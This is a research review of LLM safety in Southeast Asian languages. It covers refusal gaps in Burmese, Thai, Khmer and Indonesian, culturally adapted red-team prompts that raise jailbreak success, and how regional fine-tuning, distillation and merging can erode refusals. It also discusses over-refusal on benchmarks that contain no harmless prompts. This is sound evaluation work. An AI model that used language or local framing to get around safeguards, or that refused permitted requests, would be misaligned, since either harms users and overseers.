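Small open models do refuse much less often in languages with little data. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 refused 89.5% of harmful prompts in English and 29.5% in Burmese. Grading errors alone could explain this gap only if the grader had missed about two thirds of the Burmese refusals, and refusals are among the easiest things to grade consistently. Attackers may get useful help in Burmese less often than the refusal rate suggests, because many of the answers could be vague or wrong.

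A model's failure rate is not always lowest in English, and translating an attack does not always make it more effective, so developers can't assume either.

For commercial models in Thai and Vietnamese, the evidence supports at most a small average gap. Differences of two or three points are too small to rank languages or models, since a different judge or a few faulty prompts could reverse the order. The bypass rates of 22% to 44% from the 79-language study don't establish a larger gap, because inconsistent answers alone can raise them.

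The size of the gap in Burmese, Khmer and Lao is uncertain for commercial models. The item response study didn't include these languages. Javanese, the closest comparison, had the lowest agreement between judges and the largest share of prompts that were harder than in English. Measuring the gap in Burmese or Lao reliably would require native speakers to check the prompts and a good sample of the answers.

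## Do models miss harms that depend on local culture and law?

Models miss some harms that depend on local culture and law. Even leading models overlook about half of the local taboos and legal risks that come up as minor details in everyday requests. Small open models also comply more often when a harmful request has a local setting, but it isn't clear that culture is the reason.

### What a translated test leaves out

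A model may need local knowledge to recognise a harmful request, even one that would be harmful anywhere. For example, someone in Thailand might ask for a post falsely announcing that a town has cancelled Songkran, the new year festival, or someone might want a text message that passes for a payment reminder from a local delivery company. Other requests are a problem only in some cultures. If someone in Indonesia asks for a card to go with a bottle of wine for a Muslim host, a model would have to know that Islam forbids alcohol to point out the problem, since wine would be a fine gift in many homes.

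A test translated from English is unlikely to include any of these requests, however good the translation is. Professional translators proofread the XSafety prompts twice, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the translated sentences might not represent harm in other cultures.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for ten countries, including Indonesia. For each country, language models drafted everyday scenarios in the local language, and native speakers chose the best 100. In every scenario, the user plans a larger task without realizing that a small detail of it would break a local norm or law. In one Turkish example, the user plans to throw away bread, which people there consider disrespectful. The model being tested gets credit if it points out the problem.

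Ten leading models detected 83.2% of the problems when each was the only subject of a short message, but only 49.9% when the same problems were details in longer requests. So the models often have information about a norm but don't apply it unless the message focuses on it. They detected an average of 52.9% of the problems in the Indonesian scenarios, compared with 69.5% in the American ones. The Indonesian results ranged from 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 11% for Mistral Large 3.

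*XL-SafetyBench* also tested jailbreaks that asked for help with locally specific harms. These succeeded 38.7% of the time in Indonesian and 34.5% in American English. Each country had its own prompts, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that language made a difference. Results varied far more between models. In Indonesian, the attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.7% against Mistral Large 3. Resisting attacks didn't guarantee cultural awareness. Across all ten countries, Grok 4.20 resisted about 69% of the attacks but detected only 25% of the cultural problems.

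### Literal translations compared with adapted prompts

A fairer test of local context compares two versions of the same request. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) did this in Japanese, Korean, Thai and Khmer in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. They turned each English prompt into a literal translation, which kept the original setting, and a culturally adapted version, which kept the harmful aim but replaced the people, places and circumstances with details from local news, laws and online communities. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and experts on each culture reviewed the adapted ones.

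This gave 500 pairs in each language, covering 12 categories of harm. The researchers sent them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates in the two Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Thai, literal | Thai, adapted | Khmer, literal | Khmer, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 49.3% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
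| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4% | 33.5% | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 58.9% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.0% | 40.2% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Average | 36.0% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 60.1% |

Adapted prompts had a higher success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model. The rise averaged 9.3 percentage points, with 11.8 in Thai, 9.1 in Korean, 8.5 in Khmer and 7.9 in Japanese. In Thai the rise was largest for misinformation (20.3 points), and in Khmer for bias and hate (24.4 points).

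Gemma had the lowest rates of harmful answers to the literal prompts in both languages, but those prompts also understated its risk the most. Its rate in Khmer more than doubled with adapted prompts. The other three models already gave harmful answers to about 60% or more of the literal Khmer prompts, so adaptation made less difference. For those models, language mattered more than local details. For example, Qwen's rate on literal prompts was 22.2% in Korean and 62.7% in Khmer, a gap several times as large as the effect of adaptation in either language.

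### Could something other than culture explain the rise?

The 16 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four models answered the same prompts in each language. If the adapted prompts differed from the literal ones in some other way, that difference could have raised the rate for every model.

The study's own ratings show that the prompts differed in more than cultural depth. GPT-4.1 scored each prompt out of 5 for plausibility and for fit to its category of harm, and out of 3 for cultural depth. Cultural depth rose from 0.07 to 1.40 in Thai and from 0.15 to 2.51 in Khmer. But plausibility also rose, from 3.08 to 4.26 in Thai and from 4.49 to 4.88 in Khmer, and so did fit to the category. A literal Thai prompt about people in New York may simply be an odd request, which a model might answer vaguely or refuse.

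Thai had the smallest increase in cultural depth but the largest rise in attack success, whereas the largest rise should be where depth increased most if depth were the main cause. Across the 12 categories of harm in Thai, the two increases are almost uncorrelated. In Khmer, prompts about illegal activities had the second-largest increase in depth, but their success rate fell by 9.2 points. The samples are small and GPT-4.1's scores are rough, so these results don't rule out an effect of culture, but they make it hard to attribute the whole 9.3 points to it.

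Length is another possible explanation. Names, places and circumstances usually make a prompt longer and more specific, and Choi, Lim and Kim do not report checking for this. A more specific prompt may also get a more specific answer, which a judge model is more likely to call harmful. Equally detailed prompts set in a foreign country would be a useful control. Another would be the adapted prompts in English, which would show whether the local details matter without the local language.

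Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) included that second control in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a Korean study, and found the opposite effect. They used 670 prompts about national security and public safety in four versions, pairing English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by the amount and severity of harmful content. In English, moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score for all 14 models. On average the Korean setting lowered it by about 4 points, and in a separate comparison the Korean language lowered it by about 10.

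This may be partly because the researchers had refined their jailbreaks on mostly American models, and translation or new details broke them. When they asked directly, without jailbreaks, the average effect of language almost disappeared, and the open models complied more often in Korean than in English. The studies also used different models and subjects, so Lee and colleagues don't refute the Thai and Khmer results. But a local setting doesn't make every harmful request more effective.

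The study also leaves out harms with no English counterpart, such as a purely local taboo, because it pairs each adapted prompt with the English one it came from. It may therefore overstate how much culture affects familiar harms and miss the harms that depend most on culture.

### Prompts from local sources

Prompts originally written in the local language can fill that gap. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Malay. Some of its prompts are translations from English, some are translations adapted to local culture, and some come from local forums, social media and other native sources.

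The benchmark is good evidence on translation quality. In samples of 500, ordinary machine translation by a language model had errors in 36% of the Malay prompts and 71% of the Bengali ones. When a model criticised and corrected the translations and humans then reviewed them, the error rates fell to 3% and 12%.

But Ning and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three kinds of prompt, so the benchmark doesn't show whether native prompts are harder for models than translated ones. Even separate scores would be hard to interpret, because the instructions for adapting prompts allowed the harm to become more severe but not less. Adapted prompts may therefore be more harmful as well as more local.

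The scores show no simple pattern across languages. They combine how well a model recognises unsafe prompts with how it answers them, and lower is safer. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English and between 18 and 20 in Vietnamese, Thai and Malay. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 26.6 in Malay. Its low Thai score is partly due to over-refusal, because the model was also oversensitive to harmless prompts in Thai.

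SGToxicGuard uses local material, including slurs, more directly. This is the Singapore dataset in which Hu and colleagues found high rates of hateful tweets in Singlish, Malay and Tamil. In another of its tasks, models were given a hateful statement with a blank and had to choose one of 15 social groups to fill it or answer that they weren't sure. The table shows how often four models named a group.

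| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.0% | 8.8% | 40.5% | 8.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9% | 64.8% | 60.7% | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 93.2% |

All four models named a group less often in English than in any other language. Mistral chose a racial group for almost every statement outside English, but this could reflect a tendency to pick the same option, so its results may exaggerate its prejudice. GPT-4o mini's Tamil result is more worrying, because only 2% of its answers were invalid, a category that includes refusals, compared with 97% in English.

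A lack of training text can't be the only cause, because models also did worse in Chinese, which has plenty of it. Llama wrote hateful tweets for 75% of the Chinese statements and 33% of the English ones, while GPT-4o mini did so for 15% and 1.5%. As with Singlish, local slurs may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the tweets, including its own, were hateful.

### Whose norms count as safety?

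Most people would agree that a model shouldn't help with a scam or write slurs. They agree much less about criticism of a monarchy or a religion, which some consider harmful and others consider a basic right.

One argument for local standards is that translated tests aren't neutral. As Choi, Lim and Kim point out, they keep the social norms and legal assumptions of English-speaking countries, so a developer who uses them in Thailand has chosen foreign standards. Another argument is that local people bear the consequences of a mistake. A false rumour about a temple or mosque can endanger its worshippers, and someone who posts a model's joke about the king of Thailand could be prosecuted. Basing tests on written law at least makes the standard public. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes one benchmark, ML-Bench, that draws on regional regulations for tests in 14 languages.

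The argument against models enforcing local law is that a law can protect the powerful from the public, and a model that enforces it becomes a censor. It may also censor more than the law requires. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench*, insulting Thailand's royal family has legal consequences but criticising it is not illegal, although some people find criticism inappropriate. On this account, a model that refused all such criticism would suppress legal speech. Language is also a poor guide to jurisdiction, since a rule for Thai prompts would apply to Thai speakers in London too.

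Some Thai safety resources treat the monarchy as a category of risk. In *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) define the harm as content that "risks offending or destabilizing reverence for the monarchy", which doesn't require a threat or a false statement. To comply with Thai regulations, they left the 65 prompts in this category out of the public release, so outsiders can't check what they counted as harmful. The data for a Thai safety filter in *Typhoon 2* (2024) also has a monarchy category, with 1,732 examples in English and Thai. About half of the whole dataset is harmless, so having this category doesn't show that the filter blocks ordinary criticism.

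Models can also warn users instead of refusing. *XL-SafetyBench* includes legal scenarios on blasphemy and insulting a monarch, and it gives a model credit for pointing out the problem, whether or not the model refuses. A Thai user could learn that a joke is legally risky and still get an account of the arguments about the monarchy. For peaceful political or religious speech, a warning seems better than a refusal because it protects users without limiting what they may discuss. A warning wouldn't help a company that itself faces legal penalties for what its model writes.

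### When annotators disagree

In practice, the people who label the prompts often settle these questions. For one part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, four annotators labelled each prompt and answer as safe, sensitive or harmful, based partly on whether it was "culturally appropriate for people who live in that country". Each item got the label most annotators chose, or "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. One example of a sensitive request in the guidelines was a letter to the king of Thailand criticising the government, because it might upset some people without harming anyone.

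Just over half of the prompts in this part were labelled sensitive. The label marks contested cases, but it doesn't separate those that most annotators found sensitive from those on which they couldn't agree. The main evaluation drops the sensitive category, counting sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. A filter therefore scores lower when it allows a contested answer, which favours caution over open discussion.

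Other benchmarks deal with disagreement earlier. *XL-SafetyBench* used two native speakers per country and dropped any item that either considered invalid. The two agreed on validity at least 92.7% of the time, but only moderately on ratings. Dropping disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also remove cases that divide a society. Ning and colleagues use four levels of severity and put controversial topics near the bottom, so a mistake on one is penalized less than a mistake on a violent crime.

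These methods help little if the annotators are unrepresentative. The annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* were all university students who had passed an English test. They labelled 40% of the Filipino prompts in the contested part of the benchmark as harmful, but only 4% of the Burmese ones. This gap may reflect the prompts, since the topics differed by country, or the views of a few individuals, since there were only six Burmese speakers and three Filipino speakers.

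## What happens to refusal training when a model is adapted to the region?

Adapting a model to Southeast Asia can weaken its refusals at almost every stage, because most of the new material trains it to answer and very little trains it to decline. Many developers later merge the original chat model back in, which probably restores some refusals. Of SEA-LION, Sailor2 and SeaLLMs 3, only SeaLLMs 3 has developers who describe safety examples in its training data, and even AI Singapore's detailed accounts of SEA-LION don't report how refusals change from one stage to the next.

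### Starting from a base model or a chat model

A base model has finished pretraining but hasn't been trained to act as a chat assistant, so it has almost no refusal training to lose. Whoever turns it into a chat model decides how much refusal training to add and in which languages. A chat model already has refusal training from its original developer, mostly in English. Further training may damage those refusals, but the regional developer doesn't have to start from scratch.

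AI Singapore, a national programme supported by Singapore's National Research Foundation, has adapted both chat and base models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one version 3 model built from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and another built from the base version of Gemma 2 9B. According to its model cards, the programme trained *Qwen SEA LION v4 8B VL* from a Qwen3 chat model and *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, released in 2026, from Qwen3.6, which already worked as an assistant.

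It is less clear whether the newest version started from a chat model, which, unlike a base model, would have had refusals to lose. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) covers two models built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family. The smaller one started from a base model. The larger one started from a chat model according to the text, but from a base model according to the table of training settings.

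Other developers have built on existing open models. *Sailor2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5 base models, and *SeaLLMs 3* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) started from Qwen2. *OpenThaiGPT 1.5* (Yuenyong, Viriyayudhakorn and colleagues, 2024) is a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for Thai. Sahabat-AI is one step further removed, because its Indonesian developers built it on SEA-LION, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

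| Model | Developer | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | AI Singapore, a national programme | Llama 3.1 (chat), Gemma 2 (base) |
| SEA-LION v4 8B VL | AI Singapore | Qwen3-VL (chat) |
| SEA-LION v4.5 27B | AI Singapore | Qwen3.6 (chat) |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | AI Singapore | Nemotron 3 (base for the smaller model, unclear for the larger) |
| SeaLLMs 3 | Alibaba's DAMO Academy | Qwen2 (base) |
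| Sailor2 | Sea AI Lab, with universities and other companies | Qwen2.5 (base) |
| Typhoon 2 | SCB 10X, a Thai company | Llama 3 and Qwen2 |
| OpenThaiGPT 1.5 | Thai universities and companies, with the state's Big Data Institute | Qwen2.5 |
| Sahabat-AI | Indosat and GoTo, two Indonesian companies | SEA-LION |

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of regional text. This can strengthen refusals by helping the model understand harmful requests. Developers often have to reuse the limited text they have. For Sailor2, Dou and colleagues repeated about 1.7 billion tokens of Khmer to supply 6.5 billion tokens in the first stage of training. Lao supplied only about 0.3 billion tokens, all in the second stage.

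The same training can weaken refusals through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts regional text better. Web pages rarely contain a chatbot's refusal, so nothing in the training corrects a change that happens to weaken the model's refusals.

The two effects can cancel out. In the earlier invented example, the model refused prompts that scored above 4, and the average harmful prompt in language A scored 3.6. Suppose continued pretraining raises that average to 4.5. The model will now refuse the average harmful prompt, unless the training also raises the refusal threshold to, say, 5. In that case the model will still comply, although it understands the request better than before.

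SEA-LION v3 offers evidence of forgetting in a regional model, although the evidence concerns instruction following, not refusal. Ng and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 200 billion tokens (55% regional languages, 25% English and 20% code) and concluded that this had "eroded the instruction following capabilities". The original model scored 77.0 on IFEval, an English test of whether answers obey constraints such as a required number of sections. Their figures imply a score of about 59 after continued pretraining. Two rounds of instruction tuning, with 16.8 million request-answer pairs, then raised it to 78.8.

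Continued pretraining can undo much of what a chat model has learned, and later training on a lost skill can restore it. Refusals might well fade too, but they would recover only if the later training rewarded them.

Developers have several ways to limit forgetting. Ng and colleagues kept a quarter of the training text in English, and Dou and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of "replay", mostly English and Chinese text included to preserve existing abilities. But training on ordinary text reinforces a model's general knowledge of English much more than its refusals, so replay probably does little to preserve refusals.

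Another precaution is to change less of the model. For SeaLLMs 3, Zhang and colleagues trained only the neurons that handle particular regional languages, and left those for English and Chinese alone. Earlier research had found that such neurons make up only about 0.1% of a model's parameters. Dou and colleagues added new layers to Qwen2.5 to store regional knowledge, so that training would overwrite less of what the model had already learned. Both teams started from base models, which had no refusal training to preserve. These methods could be more useful for safety when a developer starts from a chat model.

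For v4.8, AI Singapore relied less on general web text and more on questions and answers, reasoning, code and translations paired with English. The translations might help English refusals carry over, since they teach the model to match the same content across two languages. But the Nemotron tokeniser splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser. *SEA-LION-v4.8* acknowledges that this may limit how much the model gains from more text in those languages.

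### Instruction tuning on harmless requests

Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests, so it can unintentionally weaken refusals even when the training data contains no harmful examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary instruction data. Training on harmful examples had a larger effect. If nearly every request in the training data gets a helpful answer, the model gets little or no practice in refusing.

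Regional developers use a lot of this kind of data. OpenThaiGPT 1.5 was trained on more than two million Thai instruction pairs. Sailor2 was trained on 4.8 million examples, most of them translated by GPT-4o from an English collection. In the second round of training for SEA-LION v3, chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families generated 5 million of the 7.3 million pairs.

Such data may contain some refusals, because the models that generated it have had refusal training. But they are unlikely to refuse a prompt that isn't harmful, and the first round for SEA-LION v3 concentrated on reasoning, mathematics and code, where few prompts are harmful.

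The way developers select examples can also remove refusals. For the second round of Sailor2's instruction tuning, Dou and colleagues ranked examples by two measures: a reward model's score for the answer, and perplexity, which is higher the less predictable the model finds the text. They converted both to percentiles and combined them:

rank score = (reward × perplexity) ÷ (reward + perplexity)

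Suppose a refusal is at the 90th percentile for perplexity but only the 10th for reward. Its score is 0.09 ÷ 1, or 0.09. A helpful answer at the 90th percentile for both scores 0.81 ÷ 1.8, or 0.45, so it is much more likely to be selected. A reward model that scores refusals highly would produce the opposite result, and Dou and colleagues don't report how refusals ranked. One of their low-reward examples is an answer to a toxic request that begins with an apology, but the apology could be part of the requested role-play rather than a refusal.

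The selected data was also balanced across languages and five categories of task, from coding to creative writing. Safety was not one of the categories, so nothing controlled how many refusals were kept.

Zhang and colleagues were more deliberate with SeaLLMs 3, adding both general safety data, based on moral principles they considered independent of culture, and data on topics that are sensitive in particular countries. Native speakers helped build the instruction data at every stage, writing initial questions and checking and editing the models' output.

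The "refusal-type data" in the SeaLLMs 3 paper has a different purpose, which is to teach the model to decline questions it can't answer, such as those about things that don't exist. A model could become very good at this and still help with a scam, because it is able to write one.

### Preference training and distillation

Preference training teaches a model to produce the better of two answers. It can strengthen refusals if the data includes harmful prompts and marks refusal as the better answer, but it can weaken them if the data rewards only helpfulness.

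In SEA-LION v3, Ng and colleagues used this stage mainly to make answers more helpful and closer to human preferences. They found that it encouraged longer, more helpful and more sensitive responses. They call the stage "alignment", a word that often implies safety, but they didn't measure refusals.

Dou and colleagues first trained Sailor2 on translated preference data, with answers from a Llama 3 chat model. They then generated new answers with Sailor2 and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. If the reward model scored a fluent harmful answer above a short refusal, training on its choices would make refusals rarer. Reward models can be unreliable in languages with little data, where the one Shen and colleagues tested did no better than chance.

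Problems can easily go unnoticed at this stage. An early version of Sailor2 used too many emojis, but the standard tests missed it because emojis hardly affected the reward scores. The developers had to assemble a special set of prompts to check their fix. A loss of refusals in Khmer could be missed in the same way unless someone tested for it.

The first SeaLLMs drew more directly on local judgement. According to their model card, the developers combined public instruction data with a small number of native speakers' queries, and adapted the models to local norms and laws through fine-tuning and preference training. The effect on refusals would depend on how many of those queries were harmful.

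Newer SEA-LION models rely heavily on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". For v4.8, the student writes an answer, and the training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token. The penalty for a difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

penalty = sum over tokens of [student × ln(student ÷ teacher)]

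Suppose the reply to a harmful prompt can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The student assigns these words probabilities of 10% and 90%, while the teacher assigns them 80% and 20%. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.15. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Distillation can transfer refusals very efficiently because it corrects the student at the word where it begins to comply.

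Distillation teaches the student to refuse only if the training includes harmful prompts and the teacher refuses them. AI Singapore took the v4.8 prompts from its general instruction dataset and describes no separate safety set. The teacher, a larger Nemotron model, may also refuse less reliably in Burmese than in English, and the student would then learn the same gap.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that training small models on a larger model's answers, which was meant to protect them against multilingual jailbreaks, made them less safe. This shows that training on a safe model's answers doesn't guarantee safety, but the result may not apply to SEA-LION because their method was simpler than the one used for v4.8.

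The continued pretraining data for v4.8 includes Khmer and Lao, but its later instruction data includes neither. The model may therefore have learned to understand Khmer requests better without any practice in responding to them. Its refusals in Khmer would have to carry over from English or another language.

### Merging the original chat model back in

Merging combines the weights of related models without further training. Yuenyong, Chay-intr and Viriyayudhakorn (2025), in *OpenThaiGPT 1.6 and R1*, used a method called task arithmetic to make version 1.6. It measures how far each model has moved from a shared starting model and adds up the changes. For a chat model and a regional model, the calculation for each weight is:

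merged = starting weight + a × (change in chat model) + b × (change in regional model)

The numbers a and b set how much each model counts. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the original chat model and 0.7 in the regional model. If a and b are both 1, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.3, or 1.1, so the regional training has cancelled three quarters of the chat model's change. If regional training had left the weight at 1.0, the merged weight would be 1.4, which keeps the chat model's full change. Merging should therefore preserve refusals best when refusal training and regional training have changed different weights.

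Ng and colleagues used more elaborate versions of this idea for SEA-LION v3. They merged the Llama version three times, partly to counter forgetting and partly to restore the helpfulness of the original chat models. The second merge combined their model with the original Llama 3.1 chat model and two related ones. It raised the score for following English instructions from 76.2 to 82.6 but lowered the score for Tamil language tasks from 46.6 to 35.4. The Tamil score partly recovered to 43.6 after preference training and the final merge. Restoring a chat model's behavior can therefore reduce some regional ability, at least temporarily.

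The Gemma version started from a base model, but the researchers later merged in Google's chat version of Gemma 2. The merge could have added refusals that didn't come from the model's own training, so the choice of starting model matters less than it first appears.

AI Singapore has continued to use merging to make its newer models. It says it post-trained v4.5 using only distillation and merging, and it merged the v4.8 models with Nemotron chat models after distillation. At best, merging combines a chat model's refusals with a better understanding of Burmese or Tamil, so the merged model refuses more reliably in those languages than either original model. At worst, it keeps the regional model's fluency but weakens the refusals. General scores don't show which of these happened, and AI Singapore doesn't report refusal rates before and after merging.

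### Who takes responsibility for safety

AI Singapore leaves safety largely to the people who use its models. In the card for *Gemma SEA LION v3 9B IT*, it says that current SEA-LION models "have not been aligned for safety" and that developers and users "should perform their own safety fine-tuning and related security measures." It repeats this advice in the cards for v4 and v4.5. In the v4.5 card, it also says that it didn't test the model's robustness against adversarial prompts, and it rejects liability for claims or damages.

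AI Singapore doesn't claim to have added to its models' refusals or checked them. The models may still refuse some requests. SEA-LION v4.5 started from a Qwen model that had its own refusal training, and much of that may have survived.

The warning is honest and clear, but the advice is hard to follow. A large company may have the staff to do its own safety training, but a small firm that chooses SEA-LION because it needs good Burmese would have to find or write safety examples in Burmese. It is less likely than a national programme to have the money and native speakers for that. The programme already employs both linguists and native speakers to adapt its tests, so it could much more easily do this work once for everyone.

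This division of labour is more questionable because the models are publicly funded. The National Research Foundation funds SEA-LION, and another public body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, also supported v4.5. Yet the acknowledgements for v3 and v4.8 include a disclaimer that the work doesn't reflect the Foundation's views. Such disclaimers are standard in publicly funded research, but they leave users without any public body that vouches for the models' safety.

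AI Singapore passes responsibility to the developers who build on SEA-LION, such as those of Sahabat-AI, and they may pass it on to the companies that put a model into an app. Google DeepMind's figures on SEA-LION's reach include the 38 million monthly users of GoPay, an Indonesian payment app, who have access to an assistant called Dira. Companies can add their own safeguards at any stage, but SEA-LION's terms don't ensure that anyone does.

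Documentation has also lagged behind releases. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another regional model, noted in February that no technical report or academic paper on SEA-LION v4 had appeared. The v4.8 report is much more detailed, but its safety test measures whether the model can identify inappropriate prompts and answers, not whether it refuses.

Zhang and colleagues make a much stronger promise than AI Singapore does. They write that their safety data for SeaLLMs 3 "ensures that the model can be safely deployed with cultural considerations in mind". Training data alone can't justify that promise, since a model may not learn what its developers intended. SCB 10X's Thai safety filter for *Typhoon 2* is separate from the chat models, so a company that uses only a chat model doesn't get the filter's protection.

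## Are regionally adapted models safer than the models they were built from?

Some regionally adapted models are safer than the general models they were built from, and others are much less safe. SEA-LION models built on Llama 3.1 appear to give fewer unsafe answers than Llama itself. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2 and Sahabat-AI gave about three times as many unsafe answers as the general chat models from the same families.

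It is more useful to compare an adapted model with the general chat model of the same family and size, which a company could have used instead, than with the best commercial chatbots. Those chatbots are usually larger and have had far more spent on their safety, so comparing regional models with them can't show whether adaptation made the models safer. Three benchmarks allow at least some comparisons between adapted models and their general counterparts, in Thai, in Indonesian and across seven regional languages.

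### 24 models on Thai prompts

*ThaiSafetyBench* contains 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai, covering 17 types of harm. Of these, 48.1% are translations from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a responsible model should decline. xAI's Grok 3 translated them, and Thai annotators corrected the results. Another 19.2% come from Thai data that Typhoon 2's developers had used for safety training.

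The remaining 32.7% are new. Grok 3 generated some of them, using Thai slang, names and companies, and annotators checked the output. Others are requests adapted from false stories collected by Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center, or requests for help with behaviour that breaks the rules in an official guide to Thai manners.

Ukarapol and colleagues sent the prompts to three closed commercial models, nine general open models, four models adapted to Southeast Asia and eight adapted to Thai. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every answer, and the attack success rate is the average of their results. Gemini generally rated fewer answers as harmful than GPT-4.1 did, but the two judges ranked the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.974). The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact rates, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

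The average rate of harmful answers was probably about 20%. To make the test cheaper to repeat, the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, using 46,893 answers, of which 20.5% were labelled harmful. These are almost certainly the answers from the main test, since 24 models answering 1,954 prompts would give only three more. The classifier is a rough substitute for GPT-4.1. It was right 84.4% of the time, but a classifier that called every answer safe would have been right about 80% of the time.

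Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were good at rejecting the prompts. The 7-billion-parameter version of SeaLLMs 3 came close to the closed models, while the other open models, including the other adapted ones, had higher attack success rates. Although the SeaLLMs 3 result shows that a small model can do well, larger models were consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family. This matters for regional models because many are small enough to run cheaply, including the versions of Typhoon 2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

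Prompts specific to Thailand consistently succeeded more often than general ones, but the two groups differ in more than local content. The general prompts are translated from Do-Not-Answer, which has been public since 2023 and which developers may have trained on. The Thai-specific group is all the remaining prompts, many of which concern fake news or bad manners and may give a model less reason to refuse. The earlier experiment that paired literal and culturally adapted versions of the same Thai requests is better evidence that local details matter, though it too had confounds.

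Ukarapol and colleagues also compared adapted models with the general models they were built from, and found that adaptation did not consistently make models safer or less safe. They suggest that the effect depends on whether developers included safety examples in the training data or filtered out harmful text. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits SeaLLMs 3, whose developers describe adding safety data.

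The results for Typhoon need particular caution. About 375 of the prompts come from its developers' own safety data, so Typhoon 2 may have been trained on part of the test. One of the benchmark's authors also worked at SCB 10X, the company that makes Typhoon.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. SCB DataX, SCBX R&D and SCB 10X's *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard* gives the largest Typhoon 2 model an overall attack success rate of 10.99%, but rates of 11.48% to 19.47% in the six risk areas. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every area, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

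The benchmark's main limitation is that it has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The good result for SeaLLMs 3 could therefore come from sound judgement, over-refusal or both. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to add harmless prompts.

### Ten models in Indonesian and local languages

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested models in formal and colloquial Indonesian and in three local languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It started with 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. More than half were translated from English, with details changed to suit Indonesia, such as replacing an American Social Security number with an Indonesian identity number.

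Just over 1,000 prompts deal with subjects that are sensitive in Indonesia, including religion, ethnicity, separatism and the supernatural. The researchers wrote 321 of these themselves, then used a language model to generate more and checked the results. They selected 500 prompts from the whole collection, and native speakers corrected machine-generated versions of these in colloquial Indonesian and the three local languages.

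GPT-4o judged each answer using two or three yes-or-no questions for each type of harm, and an answer counted as unsafe if it got a single "yes". The questions cover much more than help with crimes, so an answer could also fail for containing a false claim, giving advice that should come from a doctor, or presenting a supernatural belief as fact. The rates of unsafe answers are therefore not comparable with those for Thai.

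The table shows the share of unsafe answers to the 500 prompts. A dash means that the researchers didn't test the model in that language, usually because the model doesn't support it.

| Model | Kind | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | General, open | 4.4% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | General, closed | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
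| SeaLLMs 3 7B | Regional | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | General, closed | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| SEA-LION v3 | Regional | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | General, open | 11.4% | 13.2% | – | – |
| Sahabat-AI 9B | Indonesian | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General, open | 15.0% | 18.2% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General, open | 19.8% | 19.8% | – | – |
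| Sailor2 8B | Regional | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |

The regional models range from among the safest to by far the least safe. SeaLLMs 3 did well again, matching Claude 3 Haiku in formal Indonesian. This makes its Thai result more credible, but the Indonesian test, like the Thai one, has no harmless prompts.

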